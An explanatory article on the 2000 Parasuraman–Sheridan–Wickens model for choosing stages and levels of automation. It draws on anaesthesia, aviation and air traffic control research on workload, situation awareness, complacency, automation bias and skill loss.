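# Human performance as the first test of an automation design, with reliability and the cost of wrong decisions second

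## What are the criteria for judging an automation design?

A standing problem in human factors research is how to divide a job between people and machines. Engineers can build machines that gather information, interpret it, choose a course of action and carry it out. But a person usually still has to supervise the machine, correct it and take over when it stops, so being able to automate a task is not reason enough to do it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes judging an automation design first by how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, and second by the machine's reliability and the harm its wrong decisions cause. Researchers in aviation, medicine and law still use the paper's vocabulary.

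The starting point is a practical design problem of deciding which functions a machine should take over, and how far. Someone in charge of a complex system, such as an anaesthetist in an operating theatre, must use many sources of information to reach a safe decision in good time. A designer could automate several steps between the first reading on a monitor and the last adjustment of a pump.

### Stages and levels of automation

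In 2000, Parasuraman and his co-authors defined automation as a device or system that does, wholly or partly, what a person did or could do. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, cites an older, widely accepted definition by Charles Billings, in which automation controls a function or task "without human intervention". By that definition, a program that recommends a dose and then waits for the doctor's consent would hardly count as automation. The 2000 definition includes such a program because the word "partly" makes automation a matter of degree.

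"How much" has two parts. One is the kind of work that the machine does, which the 2000 paper calls the type of automation and later writers usually call the stage. There are four:

- Information acquisition is the gathering and sorting of data. A bedside monitor that draws attention to an abnormal heart rate does this.
- Information analysis combines the data into an assessment or a prediction, such as a diagnosis.
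- Decision and action selection picks what to do, such as which treatment to give.
- Action implementation carries the choice out, as an infusion pump does.

The four stages follow a simple model in which people sense information, interpret it, make a decision and respond. Psychologists would call the model crude, and the paper does not present it as a theory of the mind. It lets a designer decide separately how much of each stage to automate. A hospital, for example, could automate diagnosis completely and leave every choice of treatment to a physician.

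The other part is the level of automation, meaning how much of a function the machine does, from fully manual to fully automatic. For decisions the paper gives a scale of ten levels, adapted from one that Sheridan had drawn up with William Verplank in 1978:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
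3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out that option if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only when asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The steps between levels vary in size. An inattentive person stops the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. From level 7 up, the person has no say before the machine acts, and the levels differ only in what the person learns about the action. The numbers are therefore ranks, so it makes no sense to average them or to call level 8 twice as automated as level 4.

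A scale of automation need not have ten levels. Gawron describes a five-level scale by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, and mentions aircraft operators who recognise only three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving it coupled to the flight management computer for hours. A finer scale is also harder to apply. A 2024 review of health-care analytics, *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, used Sheridan's levels to rate the systems in 43 studies and could assign a level in only 24 of them. It rated three at level 4, ten at level 5 and eleven at level 7. For the rest, the published descriptions did not make clear who made the final decision.

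The ten levels also cover only decisions. Parasuraman and colleagues said that automation of the other stages ranges from low to high too, but they gave no numbered scale for it, so later researchers have had to write their own. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey on how fair people find automation in different parts of a judge's work, has four levels for each stage. At the low level of information acquisition, the computer gathers and displays material and offers to filter it. At the intermediate level it also highlights what is relevant, and at the high level it filters and ranks what the judge sees. At the full level it filters and ranks without displaying anything. High automation can do harm even at this early stage, because a judge who never sees the discarded material cannot notice that something in it mattered.

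A level number without a stage is thus close to meaningless. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of clinical robots, reaches a similar conclusion and recommends reporting autonomy on four dimensions: what the robot can do, what its AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who sets goals and stays accountable. These dimensions differ from the four stages, but both address the concern that a single label hides differences that matter to the people in the room.

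To compare how automated whole systems are, researchers use the degree of automation, a ranking that combines stage and level. One system counts as more automated than another if it has a higher level at the same stage, a later stage at the same level, or both a later stage and a higher level. For example, at the same level, a machine that recommends treatments ranks above one that only diagnoses.

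Degree of automation doesn't give a clear ranking when one design has a higher level of automation and the other automates a later stage. For example, one program might make the whole diagnosis alone but leave treatment to the doctor, while another leaves the diagnosis to the doctor and then lists possible treatments. Nobody can say which has the higher degree of automation, because there is no agreed way to weigh a step in level against a step in stage. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the concept of degree of automation against the automation researcher David Kaber's doubts about its use in design, and suggests both simpler and more elaborate versions of it.

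### An automated anaesthetic on the four stages

AsisTIVA, a Japanese anaesthetic system, illustrates the scheme. It controls three drugs during surgery: propofol to keep the patient asleep, remifentanil to relieve pain, and rocuronium to relax the muscles. Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*.

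At the acquisition stage, AsisTIVA takes readings from two monitors. One gives the bispectral index, a number derived from the patient's brain activity that indicates how deep the sedation is. The other gives the train-of-four count, which is how many of four electrical pulses to a nerve still make a muscle twitch.

At the analysis stage, the software fits a curve to the patient's own readings, relating the concentration of propofol to the bispectral index. It uses the curve to estimate the concentration that would hold the index at 45, the middle of the target range from 35 to 55. Pain is harder to assess because no pain monitor is in wide clinical use, so the software relies on the fact that remifentanil reduces the amount of propofol a patient needs. It looks for the remifentanil concentration beyond which adding more barely reduces the propofol needed, and treats that concentration as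 enough.

The software then sets the infusion rates, which is decision selection, and the device delivers the drugs, which is action implementation. Because the system does not wait for approval or a veto, its dosing would be at level 7 or above on the scale for decisions, though Nagata and colleagues do not rate it. An anaesthetist still watched each patient throughout the trial for signs of too much or too little drug, and the researchers insist that a specialist must be there to respond quickly if a monitor or an infusion line fails.

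AsisTIVA is highly automated at all four stages, within a narrow task. The anaesthetist's job has changed from adjusting drugs to watching a machine adjust them.

### The primary and secondary criteria

That change in the job is what the primary criteria test. In the 2000 model they are the consequences of a design for human performance, and the paper discusses four:

- Mental workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention and thought.
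- Situation awareness is knowing the current state of a system, what it means and what will happen next.
- Complacency is checking automation less than its actual error rate warrants.
- Skill degradation is the loss of the ability to do a task by hand because the machine usually does it.

The reason for putting these first, in brief, is that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them.

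After human performance, a designer applies the secondary criteria, two of which the paper names in its main text. Automation reliability concerns how often the machine is right. Decision cost is the harm done if a decision or action is wrong, and risk is that harm multiplied by the probability of the error. A rare error can therefore carry as much risk as a common one if it does enough damage.

A footnote adds further criteria: how easily the automation integrates with other systems, how it trades efficiency against safety, what it costs to manufacture and operate, and who is liable when it goes wrong. In a companion article, *Designing automation for human use* (online 2010), Parasuraman moved ease of integration out of the footnote and listed it with reliability and risk, but kept the same four areas of human performance.

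The secondary tests come later, but they are not minor. A design can pass every test of human performance and still fail because the machine is wrong too often. Financial cost appears here only in a footnote, although in many organisations the saving in labour is the reason for automating.

The trial of AsisTIVA shows how differently the two sets of criteria can judge the same design. Nagata and colleagues randomly assigned 120 surgical patients at five Japanese hospitals to the device or to manual dosing by anaesthetists. Sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate for 87% of operating time with the device and 65% with manual dosing. Most of the difference came from muscle relaxation, which was adequate for 91% of the time with the device and 72% with manual dosing. Pain relief was almost always adequate in both groups. There were no serious adverse events.

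These are good results, but they mostly concern reliability rather than the primary criteria of human performance. The trial measured only patient outcomes, namely drug effects, recovery times and adverse events. It did not measure the anaesthetist's workload, how soon an anaesthetist would notice a faulty monitor, or how well someone who had used the device for five years could dose by hand. A designer following the 2000 model would need this information before settling on level 7, especially because the device's safety depends on a specialist stepping in quickly.

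Reliability, one of the secondary criteria, differs between the device's functions. Movement by the surgeon and electrical noise from the electric scalpel disturb the muscle monitor, so automatic control is less accurate for muscle relaxation than for sedation. Nagata and colleagues therefore suggest automating muscle relaxation only in operations that need it, a limit that doesn't apply to the other two drugs.

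The consequences of wrong decisions also shaped the software. A patient who gets too little propofol may wake during surgery, so the designers set a minimum concentration that the machine maintains whatever the bispectral index. They accepted oversedation as the milder error. One patient spent much of the operation more deeply sedated than the target because the machine had already reached its minimum.

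### The procedure

Parasuraman and colleagues arrange the criteria into a procedure. The designer chooses a stage to automate and a level of automation for that stage, then applies the primary criteria by asking how the design would affect workload, awareness, complacency and skill. If the effects would be bad, the designer adjusts the stage or the level. The designer then applies the secondary criteria, which may call for another adjustment, and repeats the process until the design meets both sets of criteria. The designer does this for each of the four stages, so each stage gets its own level of automation.

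The evaluation is repeated because a change made to meet one criterion can affect another. Suppose a designer lowers a dosing machine from level 6 to level 5 because its errors could be serious. The anaesthetist must now approve every change of dose, and each approval takes attention. This alters the anaesthetist's workload, so the designer has to test it again.

In the paper's hypothetical case, earlier research or a model shows that performance improves over manual work when automation reaches level 4 and gets worse above level 6. The tests of human performance therefore narrow the choice to levels 4 through 6, and the secondary criteria help to pick a level within that range.

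The case can be illustrated with a machine that helps an anaesthetist dose a drug during surgery (the medical details are not from the paper). At level 4, the machine suggests one dose, and the anaesthetist gives that dose or another. At level 5, the machine gives the dose once the anaesthetist agrees. At level 6, it gives the dose after a short wait unless the anaesthetist stops it. Level 7, where it gives the dose first and reports afterwards, has already been ruled out because human performance worsened there. If the machine's estimates are often poor and an overdose could kill, the designer has good reason to stop at level 4 or 5, where no dose is given without the anaesthetist's consent. If the estimates are good and errors are small and easy to reverse, level 6 remains possible.

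In this example, the human performance tests have excluded level 7, and high reliability does not bring it back, because the secondary criteria are used only to choose among the levels that remain. In practice the two sets of criteria are harder to keep separate, since how people behave with a machine depends partly on how often it fails, and a much more reliable machine might justify running the human performance tests again. The order of the procedure still means that a designer cannot go straight from an impressive accuracy figure to full automation.

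The final levels are upper bounds. A recommendation of level 5 means that the evidence supports going as far as level 5, but a designer can still choose a lower level. The hypothetical case also has a lower limit, level 4, which is less strict than its upper limit. Going above level 6 makes performance worse, while going below level 4 gives up a possible improvement, which an organisation might accept if, for instance, the equipment was too expensive.

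According to the paper's abstract, the model provides "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate. That is fair if it means that designers can argue from measurements of people at work rather than from enthusiasm for the technology, but two designers with the same measurements could still choose different designs. The hypothetical case simplifies the decision by treating human performance as a single thing that rises and then falls. Real designs have four consequences to watch, and a change that reduces workload may also reduce skill. The model has no weights for combining these consequences and no way to convert a loss of awareness into an equivalent gain in reliability.

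The authors offered a qualitative guide rather than a formula. In *Designing automation for human use*, Parasuraman also calls the approach qualitative and reviews several computational and formal models that could work alongside it. He describes combining the two as an important need for future research.

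## Why was human performance put first?

The ranking in the 2000 model was a reaction to older ways of dividing work, most of which were based more on the machine than on the person working with it. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three of them, using a classification by the systems engineer William Rouse. Under leftover allocation, engineers automate every function they know how to, and people do the rest. Under economic allocation, a person keeps a function if automating it would cost more than hiring someone. Comparison allocation gives each function to the person or the machine, whichever does it better.

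### Leftovers, costs and lists

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that leftover allocation may give the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for doing them. These tasks are often difficult, because they are the ones the engineers could not automate. Automating the easy work can make them harder still, because routine work keeps operators in practice and familiar with what the process is doing. Inagaki adds that operators may not know whether they or the machine is responsible for a given function.

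Economic allocation has the same weakness and can also get the costs wrong. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA report on airliner cockpits, Wiener and Curry (1980) explain why airlines found automation attractive. According to one analysis, a large American carrier could have raised its profits by 23% by using 3% less fuel. But Wiener and Curry also quote a flight training manager who noticed "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When these pilots moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, his airline had to double their en route training time. This is one manager's account, but it describes a cost that a comparison of equipment prices with wages would miss.

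The best-known comparison comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. His group listed what people did better than the machines of the time, and what those machines did better than people:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
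| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

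A designer who took the list literally would automate everything in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people. The entries are general and have no numbers, so applying them requires data on the particular task and setting. Inagaki cites Sheridan's complaint that such data mostly do not exist. The better performer can also change during a shift, as people tire or come under time pressure. In Inagaki's example, airline pilots usually control both the aircraft's course and its height during takeoff, may hand over the height to automation during the climb, and often hand over both while cruising. They may then take one of them back for the descent. A fixed assignment of functions would not allow these changes.

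A more basic problem is that neither column has an entry for supervising a machine, a task that exists only because of automation. In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized the list more broadly, arguing that it depends on the "substitution myth", the idea that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else as it was. In their view, people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses to compare, because relying on a computer's strength gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. They advised developers to stop asking who does what and to work on making machines good "team players".

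The Fitts list also has defenders. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, argue that it captures the main regularity in automation, which is that people automate what machines do better. They also cite a 1997 review that found practitioners still used it more than any other method. But they defend it as a theory that explains decisions already made, and say it is not meant to give the engineering guidance that a designer with a new machine needs.

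Fitts's group were more careful than many of their readers. They admitted that they could not foresee what machines would one day do. They also urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down. They suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead.

### The earlier case for the operator

By 1980 microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of an airliner's cockpit. Wiener and Curry therefore asked whether designers should automate a function, and they suspected that cockpits might already be more automated than was best. They based much of their case on accidents.

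In 1979 a Swift Aire Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles with a device that detects a loss of engine power and feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. The device was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine in an emergency. Shortly after takeoff, a broken hose in the sensing mechanism set off the device on the right engine, which had lost no power. This led the crew to make the mistake the device was meant to prevent, and they shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft. The aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died.

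In another case, from 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a faulty landing-gear light while the autopilot flew. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft descended slowly into the ground.

Wiener and Curry chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases cannot show whether automation made flying more dangerous overall. In the same report, they credit another automatic device, the ground proximity warning system, with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flown into terrain. The accidents do show that a safety device can fail in a way that depends on how the crew responds to it, which a test of the device alone would not reveal.

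Bainbridge made a more general argument, mainly about industrial plants. She criticized designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. One irony is that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Another is that operators still have to do whatever the designer could not automate, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires physical skills that fade without use, knowledge that is slow to come back if seldom needed, and an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over an automatic plant without warning may not have that time. Because a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, it also demands more skill than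 usual from an operator whose skills automation has weakened.

Bainbridge calls monitoring an impossible task in some cases. She cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where little happened. An alarm can replace this constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not reliably keep them attentive, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Worse, a company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. The check cannot be left to someone unskilled. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument that such a person would not know what to look for and would be useless in a takeover.

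Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. She argued from other people's studies and from plants she knew of, and later researchers had to test many of her claims by experiment. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies from three fields, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remain. Case studies cannot show how common these ironies are, but they are evidence against the hope that better equipment would remove them.

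Charles Billings of NASA became the best-known advocate of what he called human-centred automation. *The Future Flight Deck* quotes him asking for simplicity, clarity and intuitiveness in design. The principle of human-centred automation, as Inagaki states it, is that a person must keep final authority over the machine.

Giving humans final authority and helping them perform well are different aims, though, and a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how they can conflict. After a terrain warning, the pilots of a Boeing 757 applied full thrust to climb, but they had forgotten to retract the speed brake, a panel that slows the aircraft. Inagaki argues that a machine that retracted it automatically could have prevented the crash. Acting without the pilots' approval would conflict with a strict rule of human authority, but a designer who puts human performance first has no reason to reject such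 a machine if it helps pilots do what they are trying to do.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people deal with automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator fails to monitor it or makes biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, often because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without proper regard for the effects on human performance, making the operator's role a by-product of the automation.

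Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. Suppose a manager installs a warning system that gives constant false alarms, and the staff begin to ignore it. An investigator who looks only at the staff will find disuse and may recommend more training, although the cause was the manager's decision to install the system. Parasuraman later co-wrote the 2000 model, and its ranking can be read as a safeguard against abuse because it makes designers consider the operator's role before they settle on a design.

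### The argument and its weakest premise

Put as an argument, the case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Automation changes people's work and does not merely remove some of it.
2. Designers cannot foresee every failure.
3. When an unforeseen failure occurs, a person is supposed to deal with it.
4. Therefore, a design that makes that person less capable makes the whole system weaker.

Good evidence supports the claim that automation changes people's work. Inertial navigation systems, for example, relieved crews of much of the navigating but required them to type in the aircraft's starting position. Wiener and Curry describe a crew who entered a northern latitude instead of a southern one. Neither the crew nor the system detected the mistake before takeoff, and the aircraft had to turn back because nobody could reset the system in flight.

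The claim about unforeseen failures is also plausible for systems as complex as an airliner or a chemical plant. Bainbridge observes that a simulator cannot reproduce an unknown fault and that written procedures cannot cover every possibility. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. The claim is weaker for a simple machine in a closed setting, where engineers may be able to list nearly everything that can go wrong.

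The premise that a person must step in is different because it describes a choice about how to run the system. Wiener and Curry openly treated it as an assumption. They thought an airliner without a crew was technically possible but would remain socially and politically unacceptable for the foreseeable future. Bainbridge expected people to stay involved, partly because some operations would cost too much to automate and the public would not accept high-risk systems without human involvement. These are judgements about politics and money, so they could be true of airliners but not of warehouses, and they could stop being true over time.

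The conclusion depends on this premise. If operators never have to intervene, losing skill or awareness cannot make their intervention fail. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recognise this and accept full automation where no person needs to step in. Similarly, in an emergency, Bainbridge would let the machine shut down a process if doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, operators have no time to work out what is happening, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant.

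A highly automated system may still need a person to intervene. AsisTIVA doses patients without requiring approval but relies on a specialist when equipment fails, so the specialist's skill matters. Human intervention would become unnecessary only if the system could also handle those failures safely.

Under this argument, designers can either support the person who has to intervene or remove the need for intervention. The second option becomes more tempting as AI systems outperform the people who check them. The argument rules out relying on a person to intervene when the system fails while designing a job that leaves that person unable to do so.

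### What "primary" means

Even if all the premises are true, they show only that human performance matters, not why it should come first. In the 2000 model, "primary" means only that human performance is evaluated first, and the model assigns no weights to the criteria.

Human performance comes first in that order, but it does not outweigh everything else. A designer following the model could reject a slight improvement in the operator's awareness if it led to too many extra accidents.

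One could object that only the results of the whole system matter. If a new cockpit makes pilots less skilled but reduces deaths, it seems perverse to count the loss of skill against it. Wiener and Curry give this objection some support. They list the goals of a flight as safety, comfort, economy, cooperation with other traffic and good working conditions for the crew, and say that these goals are the same whether the systems are manual or automatic. They also judge the ground proximity warning system by its results, and approve of it even though pilots often denounced its false alarms.

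The reply is that human performance is one of the causes of those results, and ordinary engineering tests leave it out. Engineers can check that a device feathers the propeller when an engine loses power, but that test doesn't show what a crew does when the device feathers the propeller of a healthy engine.

Measuring the results directly is often impractical because serious failures are rare. If an anaesthetic machine fails dangerously once in 10,000 operations, a trial of 120 operations has about a 1.2% chance of including at least one such failure. Even excellent trial results would therefore be almost no evidence that anaesthetists can cope when the machine fails. Researchers can learn much more by staging failures in a simulator and measuring how quickly people notice them and how well they recover.

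According to this reply, human performance matters because it leads to good results. All four of the model's primary criteria concern a person's ability to do the job, and none covers whether the job is worth having. Bainbridge did care about that, and describes monitoring without the skill to take over as one of the worst types of job, very boring but very responsible. She mentions a plant where operators on the night shift switched to manual control unless the management was present. An employer might reasonably reject such a job even if the plant ran perfectly, but the reason would have to come from outside the 2000 model.

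The reply also depends on evidence that the measures predict results. If operators with poor awareness scores recovered from staged failures as well as everyone else, those scores would give a designer little reason to reject a design.

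## What does automation do to workload, awareness, monitoring and skill?

Workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill each have their own methods of measurement, and some of these are much more direct than others.

### Mental workload

Automation often reduces work, which is often why organisations adopt it, but someone has to set the machine up, switch it on and check what it does. According to the 2000 model, people can end up with more work than before if the automation is hard to engage or needs a lot of data entry.

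Suppose setting up an aid takes 40 seconds of a person's attention and saves 5 seconds of work in every minute it runs. The time saved matches the setup time after eight minutes. If the situation changes every five minutes and the person has to set the aid up again, each setup takes 40 seconds and saves only 25. In 1993, Alex Kirlik used a model of this kind of task to show that leaving an aid off can be the sensible choice.

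The timing of the extra work also matters. Earl Wiener, who co-wrote the 1980 NASA report on cockpits, called automation clumsy if it helps when there is little to do and adds work when the operator is busiest. A flight computer leaves the crew little to do during cruise, but they may have to reprogram it just before landing if air traffic control changes the runway.

The usual measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, a person rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100. The person then looks at all 15 possible pairs of these aspects and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times that an aspect wins is its weight. Here is an example with invented ratings:

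| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance (higher means worse) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

The overall score is 990 divided by 15, or 66. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here would be about 52, so scores from the two methods are not interchangeable. Comparing different people is also hard, because one person's 60 may be another's 40. The safest comparison is between the same people's ratings under different conditions.

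A secondary task measures workload without relying on anyone's opinion. While doing the main job, the person also does something simple, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. If the main job takes more attention, less is left for the tone, and the person responds late or misses it. The method works only if people keep putting the main job first, and the extra task can interfere with that job.

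Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, found that automation can raise workload even for experts. Sixteen certified air traffic controllers worked in a simulator built from operational equipment. They used paper strips describing each flight, electronic strips that indicated conflicts between aircraft, or a more automated tool that looked for conflicts and let them try out a plan before using it. They handled light and heavy traffic, and took turns as the radar controller and as the data controller, who works alongside. They rated their workload on the NASA-TLX and on a scale made for air traffic control.

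Heavier traffic increased workload, and so did more automation. Eye tracking showed that with more automation, data controllers looked less at the radar display and more at the new tool, which may explain the added workload. In heavy traffic, radar controllers needed the data controllers' help, and Willems and Heiney conclude that the tool's benefits no longer made up for losing that help.

The controllers had never used the tool before, so some of the extra workload may have come from learning it. Wherever expert observers saw a difference in performance between the sets of tools, they rated the controllers higher with more automation. A designer who relied only on those ratings would have approved the tool, and might not have learned that it left controllers with less spare capacity.

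*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) makes the related point that automation can harm the performance of the whole system if it doesn't meaningfully reduce an operator's load, or only makes that load more diffuse. Watching a tool is diffuse work of this sort, and it is easy to leave out when counting the tasks a machine has taken over.

### Situation awareness

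Mica Endsley, the engineer who did most to develop the idea of situation awareness, treats its three parts as separate levels. An air traffic controller who knows the height and heading of two aircraft has the first level. Realising they are converging is the second, and knowing they will be too close in four minutes is the third.

Her best-known measure of it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions about what was going on. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Willems and Heiney used SAGAT to ask controllers about such things as aircraft types, headings, distances between aircraft and whether pilots were complying with instructions.

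SAGAT compares what people believe with what is true, which a self-rating can't do because people don't know what they have missed. However, it tests memory, and a controller who doesn't remember an aircraft's heading may know exactly where to find it, which might be enough on the job. Willems and Heiney also built their own tool, which used data from the operational system to question controllers, and recorded how long they took to answer and whether they were right.

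The researchers report lower awareness with the limited automation than with either of the other two sets of tools, but they also report that their objective measures and the controllers' ratings of their awareness of potential violations showed lower awareness with full automation. More automation lowered awareness overall, but how much a particular tool lowered it depended partly on how the researchers measured it.

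*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) lists three reasons why automation might reduce awareness. People may become less vigilant because they trust the machine to detect problems. They may process information passively because they no longer have to use it to make decisions. The automation may also change the feedback they get, as when an autopilot takes away the feel of the controls.

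Researchers tested how people cope when automation fails by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend or make decisions. People's control ranged from doing the task by hand to leaving it all to the program. After the researchers made the program fail, people who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions than people who had worked by hand. Lower awareness went with slower decisions, and people who had kept some control lost less awareness.

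The awareness scores also suggest that passive processing was the most likely of the three reasons, as Endsley and Kiris concluded. People under full automation knew the basic facts about as well as the others did, so they had evidently been looking at the display, but they understood less of what the facts meant. If Endsley and Kiris are right, putting more information on the screen would probably not solve the problem.

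The experiment links awareness scores to what happens after a failure, and the argument for the primary criteria needs that link. It doesn't prove that low awareness caused the slow decisions, because full automation could have caused both. People who haven't been making decisions may be slow to start again even if they know exactly what is going on.

### Complacency

A person with several tasks can sensibly check the automated one less often, as long as the machine works well. Complacency means checking it too rarely.

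Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, were the first to show experimentally how this complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. The system missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

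For some participants, the automation's reliability was constant, either high (it detected 14 of every 16 malfunctions) or low (9 of 16). For the others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation caught roughly a third of its failures, compared with roughly four-fifths for those whose automation varied.

Consistent behaviour seems to have been enough to make people in the group with constant automation stop checking, even though some of them had a machine that missed nearly half of the malfunctions. A machine whose behaviour kept changing gave people a reason to watch it.

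When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the automation's reliability made no difference. This suggests that boredom was not the main problem, at least in sessions of half an hour. People missed failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel. A designer who tests monitoring on its own could therefore overestimate how well people will do it alongside their other work.

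Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures alone do not show complacency. If each fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds and an operator looks at the gauge every 20 seconds, the operator will miss about half of the faults. But if looking more often would cause worse mistakes elsewhere, the operator is dividing attention as well as possible and is not complacent. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an operator should check and then show that the operator checks less often.

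In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey measured checking directly, without waiting for somebody to miss a failure. They compared the information people looked at before accepting a machine's diagnosis with the information needed to verify it. People who had experienced the machine's failures in training checked more thoroughly than people who had only been warned about them.

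### Automation bias

Complacency is a problem in how people monitor a machine. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described a related problem in how people make decisions with a machine's help, which they called automation bias. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it.

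Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students that measured both. The students did eight simulated flights in which they had to keep a symbol on a moving target, report when they passed points on a map and respond to gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong advice on another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the instruments were always accurate.

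Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups had the same events on the same displays, so the aid had made students worse at noticing them. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it on an average of 3.92 of six occasions, even though the instruments contradicted it. Nearly a quarter followed it every time, and only one never did.

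They followed the aid's advice even though they underrated its reliability. The aid was right about 94% of the time, but their average estimate was about 82%, so too much trust in the aid doesn't seem to explain their behavior. Telling people how reliable a machine is may therefore do little to stop them from following it, because their beliefs about its reliability don't always determine whether they follow its advice.

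Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it didn't. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are. Wrong responses had no consequences in this experiment, but in an aircraft one of those 12 events might be an engine fire.

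People with the aid found the tasks as difficult as people without it did, and reported as much effort. They also didn't track the moving target any better, as they might have if the aid had freed much of their attention.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in 1998 that airline pilots, who have more experience and more at stake than students, also made both kinds of error in a simulator. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that novices and experts are both prone to complacency and automation bias, and that practice or instructions alone will not prevent either. They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person to check the machine may not help much.

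Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. The overlap is clearest for omission errors, because someone who misses a fault when the machine doesn't report it has usually also failed to check. In commission errors, people may follow wrong advice because they never looked at the instruments, or because they looked and discounted them. Only the first is complacency. Putting the instrument readings next to the advice would therefore help people who don't look, but do little for people who look and follow the advice anyway.

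### Skill

Researchers measure skill loss by asking people to work without automation. Most of the best evidence comes from airline pilots, who spend much of their time supervising automated systems but must be able to fly without them.

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They varied the level of automation, graded the pilots' flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved in manual flight. Many of their mistakes came in tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step or recognising an instrument failure.

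Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This is only an association among 16 pilots, but it suggests that automation affects pilots differently. Some may use the time it frees to follow the flight closely, which keeps them practising the mental part of the job, while others think about something else.

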